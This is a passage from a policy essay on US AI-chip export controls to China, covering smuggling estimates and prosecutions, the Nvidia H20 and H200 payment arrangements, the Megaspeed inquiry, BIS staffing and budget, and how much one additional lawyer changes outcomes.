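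Documents that name specific chips show far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total, and at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. They are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips than of how many are smuggled.

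### What prosecutors have shown

#### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

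Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to 10. When the department last updated its announcement, in January 2026, both were in custody awaiting further proceedings. Hsu, who faced up to 10 years, was on bond and due to be sentenced on February 18.

Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the operation. At about $25,000 each, that would be roughly 2,000 H100s that never reached their buyers. Epoch, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that did reach China. The government may have stopped about as many chips as it missed. That is a good result for one investigation, but each number is less than 1% of Epoch's estimate of all smuggling.

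#### The Super Micro indictment

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced a much larger case in March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Each faced three counts, for conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The smuggling and fraud counts each carry up to five years in prison.

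The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the full $2.5 billion worth as smuggled, but according to the indictment, most of the servers went to China, so Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

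At the average price of these servers, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will take nearly two weeks to make that much computing power in 2026. One alleged scheme was therefore supplying China at more than half Huawei's 2026 rate, at least for about three weeks.

The case has grown since March. Sun pleaded guilty in October, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that the conspirators had also diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei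 Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027.

The December charges complicate Epoch's estimate, which treats Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. If some of the same servers appear in both, the total is too high.

Super Micro's staff put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025, but prosecutors say Liaw then got around it by arranging for another company to order more than 1,000 servers on Megaspeed's behalf (Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026)).

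#### How much of the smuggling has reached court

At the same average price, Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $11.7 billion. Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case together involve less than a quarter of that, even if every server in the indictment reached China. Other cases add to the total. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a California company owner accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In a Florida case that Fortune described in May 2026, prosecutors said 400 older A100 chips had reached China, but law enforcement disrupted attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s.

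Prosecutions can also reduce smuggling by deterring people who haven't started. Deterrence could easily prevent more smuggling than the seizures do, but there is no good way to measure it. The Super Micro defendants were allegedly moving their largest volumes in spring 2025, more than two years after the chip controls began. If so, the threat of prison had not deterred them by then.

### What fewer chips have done to Chinese models

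If computing power alone determined how good a model is, Chinese developers would be far behind. According to Epoch AI, the world's new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's computing power has what America had about two years earlier.

The real gap looks much smaller. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair substitute for comparing countries, though it misses closed Chinese models and unreleased American ones.

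- **Four months:** Epoch AI finds this average lag since January 2026 on its index of general capability.
- **Two to three and a half months:** *How far behind is open-source AI?* gets this for mid-2026 from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.
- **Four to six months, or eight to ten:** *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks. The lag is shorter on those with public questions and longer on those that keep their questions private.

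The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that some developers train their models to do well on known questions, so the shorter lags are probably underestimates. But even a lag of ten months is much less than two years.

#### Why a small gap doesn't show that controls failed

A developer needs only enough chips for one good training run, whatever its share of the world's supply. Training DeepSeek-V3 took as much computation as a few thousand H100s can do in a month. Chinese developers can also read published research and train on the answers of American models, so they don't have to repeat every expensive experiment American companies have run. A company that learns from another in this way will usually need less computing power than the company it learns from.

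Computing power also determines how many people and automated agents can use a model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and half to serve roughly a billion users. China's companies together had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI. They could have a model almost as good as OpenAI's and still be unable to serve nearly as many people, or run as many copies to work on weapons or AI research. Someone who supports controls because of what large numbers of AI agents could do should care more about how many copies China's companies can run than about their models' benchmark scores.

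Chinese developers have described the same problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.

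A company that wants Beijing to let it import H200s has a reason to make these complaints even if it has enough chips. But admitting a shortage also makes the company less impressive to customers and investors. Some Chinese companies say the opposite. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim along with a leaked DeepSeek transcript. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese hardware can now train large models, although perhaps slowly and at high cost.

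Black-market prices are better evidence than either set of statements. In China, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Nobody would pay that if legal or Chinese chips were good enough, so the controls must be keeping some buyers from getting what they want. At those prices, a fixed budget buys only half to two-thirds as many chips.

#### Why a large gap in chips doesn't show that they succeeded

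The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to MUFG's figures, even though most of its members can buy as many Nvidia chips as they like. Its companies have spent less than American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and no export rule required those purchases.

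China's leading AI companies also have less money. Six of them together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips is probably one cause, because it limits how much computing power they can sell, but low prices and a smaller market for business software matter too.

### What China would have without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. That depends on their budgets and on whether Beijing would still have steered buyers toward Huawei. It also depends on supply. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, so some of the chips that China didn't get went to American companies, which further widened the gap in computing power between the two countries.

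In late 2023, Nvidia said that China and the other destinations newly subject to license requirements had brought in about 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China could have kept a 20% share of the world's computing power without the controls, they have had a large effect. But American spending has grown so fast since 2023 that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. If it had shrunk at the same rate as the share of everyone else outside the five big American companies, it would be about 16%, and Beijing's preference for Chinese chips could have reduced it further, to perhaps 12%.

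The table compares those two guesses with China's actual share at the end of 2025, under different estimates of smuggling. It assumes a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents and 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's actual share | Reduction if it would have had 20% | Reduction if it would have had 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect enforcement) | 5.5% | 14.5 points | 6.5 points |
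| 290,000 | 6.8% | 13.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 660,000 | 8.5% | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1.6 million | 12.7% | 7.3 points | None |

The controls reduced China's share in seven of the eight cases, often substantially. In the eighth, smuggling at the top of the range Epoch considers likely cancelled the reduction. Under the middle estimate of smuggling, if China would have had a 20% share without the controls, smuggling undid about a fifth of the reduction that perfect enforcement would have achieved. If China would have had 12%, smuggling undid nearly half.

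These rough calculations leave out two things that could matter. In every row, counting rented chips would reduce the effect on what Chinese companies can use. The table also holds Huawei's production fixed, but without any controls, Huawei could have had its chips made at TSMC with Korean memory. China might then have made many more chips of its own, although fewer Chinese companies would have wanted them.

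Stopping a scheme as large as the one that allegedly moved $510 million of servers in spring 2025 would keep about 0.13% of the world's end-of-2025 computing power out of China. Selling China the million H200s that the January 2026 rule could permit would give it computing power equal to about 4.5% of that total, roughly 35 times as much.

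## Whether lawyers or political leaders decide the outcome

President Trump himself decided to let China buy H200s. That decision could affect much more computing power than stopping even a large smuggling scheme would. If politicians make every decision of that size, most lawyers in this field are working on smaller ones.

Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 help to test this, because outsiders can see part of what the politicians wanted, what lawyers did about it and where the law was an obstacle. They aren't a fair sample and probably understate lawyers' influence. All four made the news because politicians were involved, and legal advice is confidential, so nobody outside the government knows which ideas its lawyers stopped.

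### The AI Diffusion Rule after BIS stopped enforcing it

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster, and before anyone had fully worked out a replacement. The decision was political, because a new administration disliked its predecessor's policy, and there is no public sign that BIS's lawyers thought the rule was illegal.

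An announcement can't repeal a regulation, so the rule remained law until November 19, 2026, 555 days after the announcement. But the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Exporters were therefore subject to a valid rule that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce.

The promise protected them less than it seemed to. The government generally has five years to seek penalties for an export violation, so a sale in June 2025 could lead to a case as late as June 2030, during the next president's term. Repealing a regulation doesn't usually excuse earlier violations of it. A company facing criminal charges could argue that officials had told it the sale was allowed, and courts take that defense seriously. The argument is much weaker in a civil case, because the Supreme Court has been very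 reluctant to hold the government to its employees' assurances. The chance that BIS would later punish such a sale was surely small, but a bank making a ten-year loan couldn't ignore it.

It was also unclear what BIS had promised not to enforce. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the older text that required a license to send advanced chips to China and dozens of other countries, and the November 2026 rule had to restore that text. Taken literally, the promise therefore covered the main license requirement for shipping an H100 to Beijing. BIS plainly didn't mean that, and it kept requiring the licenses. But exporters had to guess which parts of the rule still applied, and the argument over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries lasted until May 2026.

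Companies bore almost all of this uncertainty. Suppose an Indian data center operator borrowed money in late 2025 to buy 5,000 H100s. Before the Diffusion Rule, the sale needed no license. The rule as written required one, but BIS had said it wouldn't enforce the rule. Borrowers normally promise in a loan agreement that they comply with all applicable laws, and this one arguably couldn't. Either the bank's lawyers had to write an exception into the promise, or the bank had to charge more for the risk or turn down the loan.

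None of this was legally necessary. ECRA lets BIS skip public comment, so its lawyers could probably have drafted a repeal within weeks, restored the older text, and made both effective on publication. The delay most likely happened because political leaders hadn't agreed on a replacement. Most of the legal judgment during those 18 months came from private lawyers, who had to tell clients how much to trust an announcement.

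### Whether the government can take a share of chip sales

In August 2025, a few weeks after agreeing to license Nvidia's H20 for China again, the Trump administration said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. AMD agreed to similar terms for one of its chips. Lawyers outside the government quickly raised two objections.

One legal objection comes from ECRA, which forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The administration could answer that the 15% payment was the price of market access, not a processing fee. That distinction is weak because Nvidia would have been paying to get its applications approved. The administration could also call the payment voluntary, but Nvidia couldn't ship without a license.

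The other comes from the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The government may still charge exporters for a service, but the fee must roughly match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. The H20 share also depended on value, and at 15% it was 120 times the harbor charge's rate of 0.125%. On $1 billion of sales it would have come to $150 million, more than half of BIS's annual budget, so nobody could plausibly present it as the cost of reviewing applications.

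Nvidia's lawyers never had to argue this in court. According to Evans, Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told two House committees in December 2026 that Nvidia had declined to pay without a legal requirement, and it paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped. Refusing was easy because little money was at stake. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

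#### The tariff on the H200

The H200 could have involved much more money, and the administration found a better legal structure for it. Trump considered shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and Jensen Huang told him that 25% would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump chose 25% anyway. In January 2026 he imposed it as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. A sale to China then works as follows:

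1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The chips travel to the United States for testing, as BIS's January 2026 policy requires.
3. The importer pays the 25% tariff when the chips arrive.
4. Nvidia exports them to China under its license and pays nothing further.

Formally, the government is taxing an import, so neither the Export Clause nor ECRA's ban on fees clearly applies. The President's authority comes from a 1962 trade law on imports that threaten national security. The tariff raises money from these sales only if the importer can't claim drawback, the refund that customs law normally allows on goods that are later exported.

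This structure is vulnerable because the tariff exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so it falls largely on chips headed abroad. In *Turpin v. Burgess*, an 1886 case about tobacco, the Supreme Court said that the Export Clause also covers duties imposed on goods because they are intended for export. A challenger could argue that a tariff with these exemptions is such a duty. The government would reply that the chips are imports and that Congress let the President decide which imports to restrict. The challenge would be credible, though weaker than one against the 15% share.

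No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Nvidia never paid the 15% share, so there was nothing to sue over. A company that has paid the tariff can ask the Court of International Trade for a refund, generally within two years, and ECRA's limits on court review don't apply to tariffs. But few H200s reached China before shipments stopped, and Nvidia needs licenses from the administration it would be suing. Competitors and members of Congress would probably struggle to show the kind of injury that a lawsuit requires.

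Trump decided whether China could have the chips and how much the government would take. Lawyers changed how the government collected its share, and they had more say over the license conditions, which Teter discussed with Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. Neither legal objection would have stopped the sales. By answering both objections, the lawyers who designed the tariff made it easier for Trump to go ahead. A lawyer who worked on the tariff but opposed the sales would still have been helping to make them possible.

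### The Megaspeed inquiry

The inquiry into whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China raises the question of whether a company's lawyer can change the course of an investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of December 1. A week later, prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged that conspirators had diverted servers for Megaspeed.

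The best evidence on the inquiry is Teter's sworn testimony and the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials, some of whom spoke to Reuters and others to the *New York Times*. AsiaOne carries the Reuters story as *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), and Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarizes the *Times* account.

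| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its own monitoring finds suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
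| 2025 | Teter raises the case with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directs him to the enforcement officials | Teter's testimony |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the agents and says Kessler has allowed the contact; they decline to meet him; Kessler tells them to work "by the book" | Unnamed officials, though Teter confirms that he contacted the agents |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help and, by its own account, gets little | Singapore's government, in press reports |
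| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department asks Commerce to pause its work | Unnamed officials |
| After the June inspection, date not given | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |

Teter's testimony supports the central allegation about August. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed after Jensen Huang and others met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. When he asked the agents, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

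The evidence doesn't establish that his contact caused the transfer to Justice. Stanciuc reports that some officials thought it breached procedure and could taint the case. But prosecutors have an ordinary reason to ask an agency to stand back, since a separate interview can reveal their evidence or produce conflicting statements. In their joint statement, the departments describe the transfer as following the June inspection and don't mention Nvidia's August contact. If Justice made its request in writing, the request would probably show which explanation is right.

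BIS says it conducts "all enforcement strictly by the book." Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance, as an American company does. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. The two departments point out that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under this administration. Some former Commerce officials, however, allege failures to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

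The law did little to prevent the contact. A company's lawyer may ask investigators about a case, and obstructing an agency's investigation is a crime only if the person acts corruptly. The agents themselves kept Teter from learning more.

#### Why the listing took 17 months

A better test of political control is who decided to keep Megaspeed off the Entity List. Commerce did not add the company and six affiliates until late November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, and may have left a gap for less powerful chips, according to Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

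The government can list a company without proof of a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. A listing also binds every seller, unlike Nvidia's block. The $787 million of chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported after the block would come to about 44,000 H100-equivalents at the server prices in the Super Micro case.

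Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, as CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026) reports. Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said on November 13. Three days later, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker.

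Under the rules, though, Commerce can't block a listing by itself. Any department on the interagency committee can propose one, and the committee normally has to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal. State, Defense and Treasury would have had three of the five votes if Treasury took part. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result, so it could have been slow to circulate a proposal or to publish the decision. Or perhaps no department formally proposed a listing, or one did, lost the vote and appealed. Prosecutors might have wanted to delay a listing to protect their case, although Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025.

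If Bessent is right about the other departments' views, a lawyer at State or Defense who knew the procedure could have tried to force a vote, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

#### What Congress did

The chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang for a closed briefing on November 4, 2026. On November 19, Democratic Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick whether his department had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement and requested documents by December 1. House committees interviewed Huang that day and Teter the next. On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) said Lutnick had agreed to testify voluntarily on December 17, a week later than the date first reported.

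The pressure comes from both parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that other lawmakers have raised the possibility of taking export controls away from Lutnick, withholding the department's money or removing him. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him.

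On December 7 the House committees released the transcript of Teter's interview, and their chairmen called for further investigation and stronger export controls, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. Lawyers on committee staffs help prepare such interviews, and this one provided much of the public record of Nvidia's contact with BIS. But the interview took place more than a year after the contact, when most of the chips in question had presumably been delivered or sold elsewhere.

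### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

Within days of Bessent's remark about the pen, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy.

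Agencies almost never say this about their own regulations. BIS may have been crediting Bessent and the White House, or Commerce may have been disowning a rule it didn't want. The public evidence fits either explanation.

Who wrote the rule probably makes no legal difference. ECRA gives the Commerce Secretary the power to issue export rules, so neither Treasury nor the National Security Council could have issued this one. But the statute doesn't require anyone at Commerce to have written the rule, as long as Commerce adopts it.

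Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its text, because lawyers had generally expected some of the changes, according to Morrison Foerster, and drafters would have had trouble writing all of it in a week. They had to remove most of the Diffusion Rule while keeping two useful parts, cover related items under several classification codes, and give certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. Whichever department drafted those passages, someone who knew the EAR well must have worked on them. The rule also uses BIS's existing test of where a company or its parent has its headquarters. Treasury's sanctions lawyers are more used to counting ownership shares, which suggests that the drafters borrowed from BIS or had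 its help.

Political leaders at Treasury and the White House appear to have decided that there would be a rule and that it would take effect immediately. Lawyers had to settle how the rule would treat linked data centers, chips inside foreign machines and later changes in a data center's customers. This work was important, but a BIS lawyer who had spent years preparing for it could have seen it go to Treasury instead.

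### Which decisions lawyers influenced

| Episode | Who made the main decision | What lawyers influenced | What the law prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | The new administration's leaders | What companies did during the 18 months | Repeal by announcement |
| H20 and H200 sales | President Trump | The form of the payment and the license conditions | Possibly, collection of the 15% share |
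| Megaspeed | Apparently Commerce's leaders, on the listing; Justice, on the criminal case | What investigators told Nvidia's counsel, perhaps, and what Congress later learned | Very little |
| November 2026 rule | Treasury and the National Security Council | Definitions and scope | Publication without Commerce's approval |

There is no public evidence that a lawyer acting as legal adviser changed a decision in any of these episodes about whether China, or a company suspected of supplying it, could have the chips. Lawyers influenced how the government carried out such decisions and what companies did when the text of the rules was unclear. This influence can still affect where a lot of computing power goes, as it may have when law firms advised on sales to Chinese subsidiaries in 2025.

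Lawyers and political leaders overlap more than the table suggests. Kessler practiced trade law before he took over BIS, and he and Teter worked out license terms that would have governed as many as a million H200s. Their positions gave both men influence, and legal training helped them use it. A lawyer who wants to affect the largest decisions probably needs a job that involves more than giving legal advice.

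The law constrained the government most when a company could refuse to pay until someone showed it a legal requirement. It did much less to prevent delay. BIS left the Diffusion Rule on the books for 18 months and kept Megaspeed off the Entity List for 17 months after inspecting the company, and no court was likely to order BIS to act sooner. ECRA gives officials broad powers and few deadlines for using them, so a lawyer inside BIS could urge the secretary to act but could seldom tell him that the law required it. Congress could change that by requiring a public decision within a fixed time after an inspection like the one at Megaspeed, and committee lawyers would help write the requirement.

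## What one more lawyer adds, and what happens when lawyers change sides

Politicians leave some decisions about AI chips to lawyers, but a lawyer's impact in one of these jobs is only what would have gone differently without her. If forty good candidates applied, that may be very little. At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024, it could be a lot, unless the work can't move forward without someone more senior.

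### How short of people BIS is

By spring 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg investigation. That implies roughly 430 remained. Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and handles licenses, lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licensing. Ten of its twelve most senior posts changed hands. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for a decade or more.

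These counts probably leave out the lawyers who clear BIS's rules and bring its cases, because they work for Commerce's Office of General Counsel. There doesn't seem to be public data on their turnover.

Licenses also take longer. The average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20% fewer than in a typical year between 2019 and 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these figures from BIS's annual reports in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Chip companies reported an average wait of 76 days for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025.

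A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the volume fell partly because of the 43-day government shutdown and partly because companies filed 15% fewer applications. The shutdown can't explain the annual report's figures, because it began on October 1, 2025, the day after fiscal 2025 ended. Fewer applications could account for much of the fall in volume, but they should have shortened the wait.

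The other two explanations are missing staff and tighter control from the top. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so at five minutes each he would need over eight hours. Former Commerce officials who spoke to CBS News also complained of "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick. The person who defended BIS said that leaders had taken more control but hadn't caused a backlog. If the critics are right, another licensing officer would mostly add to the number of licenses waiting for Kessler's review.

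Enforcement looks different. In 2025, a few months into the departures, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) hadn't seen investigations slow down. But Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that his enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. He has 299 enforcement positions and wants 669, and he wants to raise the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

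The overseas figure has grown, at least on paper. In June 2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and Kessler was asking for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers visit foreign buyers and check where controlled goods are. The 25 may include other kinds of staff, so it may not be comparable with the 12. In August 2025, Reuters reported that BIS hadn't filled its vacancies for these officers in China.

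#### From a freeze to a proposed doubling

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had given BIS, more than a tenth of the agency's budget. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, jointly objected. They argued that the law didn't let the administration accept only part of the emergency money, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

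Within three months, the administration was asking for a large increase, and the dispute shifted to how much to add. The administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026. The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and Congress settled on $235 million. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $450 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full amount, and a November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $414 million.

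Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The $252 million Applied Materials settlement was about twice the enforcement unit's annual budget, but BIS can't count on a case that large every year.

None of the 2027 money has arrived. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects another stopgap until February or March. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at the previous year's funding level, so BIS probably can't fill most of the proposed posts before spring.

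When the money comes, little of it will go to licensing or rule writing. The request covers 290 more agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The title of Sheppard Mullin's alert, *More Guards, No Guides*, makes the same point.

### What the jobs pay

*Export Analyst* (2026), a March 2026 vacancy notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shows what a policy job pays. For an in-house legal job outside a chipmaker, a useful comparison is *General Counsel*, a posting from GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance. The job's legal work includes export control questions. The rest of the table uses the federal pay scale for Washington and the associate scale that most of the largest law firms adopted in late 2023.

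| Job | Yearly salary |
|---|---|
| New agency lawyer, federal grade GS-11 | From about $85,000 |
| BIS export analyst, GS-13 | $121,785 to $158,322 |
| Experienced agency lawyer or BIS engineer, GS-14 | About $144,000 to $187,000 |
| Senior agency lawyer, GS-15 | About $169,000 to $197,000 |
| General counsel at GovAI | $150,000 to $210,000 |
| Large-firm associate, first year | $225,000 plus bonus |
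| Large-firm associate, eighth year | $435,000 plus bonus |

A first-year associate at a large firm earns more than a career government lawyer is likely ever to earn. Export counsel at a chipmaker probably get a base salary between a senior official's and a senior associate's, but their stock can be worth more than the salary. The federal government forgives the remaining balance on many student loans after ten years of public service, which is a significant benefit for government lawyers with large debts.

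The pay gap makes it hard for an agency to keep people once they have a few years of experience, so a lawyer willing to stay for ten years offers something few other applicants will.

### What one hire changes

Suppose a Commerce Department lawyer prepares emergency orders that bar suspected smugglers from buying American goods, and in a year her orders keep 10,000 H100s (an invented figure) from prohibited buyers. How much she added depends heavily on what would have happened if she had turned the job down.

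| Without her | H100s stopped | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly equal candidate takes the job | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| The post stays empty and colleagues cover the urgent cases | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| An equally able candidate takes it but wants firmer proof before acting | 5,000 | 5,000, if her extra cases are sound |

Her judgment matters more than her skill only in the last row. If the cautious candidate was right and half of the additional orders affect innocent buyers, she has stopped 2,500 smuggled chips and 2,500 lawful ones.

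Her superiors also have to sign the orders, and if they sign only half of those that she or anyone else drafts, every number in the table halves. But if the runner-up takes another post that would have stayed empty, the field still gains a whole lawyer. So being replaceable in one particular job matters less in a field with many unfilled posts.

#### Which case fits each employer

The empty-post case fits BIS enforcement best. The agency says it has more leads than people, and both appropriations committees want to pay for more staff. But most of the new posts are for agents. If Congress doubles the number of agents without adding lawyers to Commerce's General Counsel's office, cases could pile up there, and a lawyer who brings administrative cases would then add more than she does now.

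**BIS licensing** is also short of staff. A company can't ship chips that need a license until BIS decides, so a shortage of licensing officers delays both lawful and dangerous sales, whereas a shortage of enforcement officers lets smuggled chips through. An additional licensing officer mostly helps American exporters, which may be a good reason to take the job but is the opposite of what some applicants want. The value of an additional rule writer is harder to judge. BIS has lost people who knew the regulations well, but its leaders took 18 months to settle on a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and more drafters wouldn't have made them decide sooner.

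Law firms are closest to the first row. They pay enough to attract plenty of able people, and dozens of experienced BIS officials have recently started looking for jobs. A partner can still make a difference by reading an unclear rule more strictly than her colleagues would, provided her clients stay with her. If a firm didn't hire a particular ordinary associate, it would probably find someone nearly as good within weeks.

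A chipmaker will fill a senior compliance post whether or not a particular lawyer takes it, so that lawyer's effect depends on whether the runner-up would refuse the same sales. Nvidia's search for a compliance chief is the clearest example. If the company gives the job real power, two candidates with the same résumé could make very different decisions about a customer like Megaspeed. The same comparison applies to congressional committee staff, but a chair usually picks someone who shares his views, so the runner-up would often have recommended the same bill.

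### How people get in

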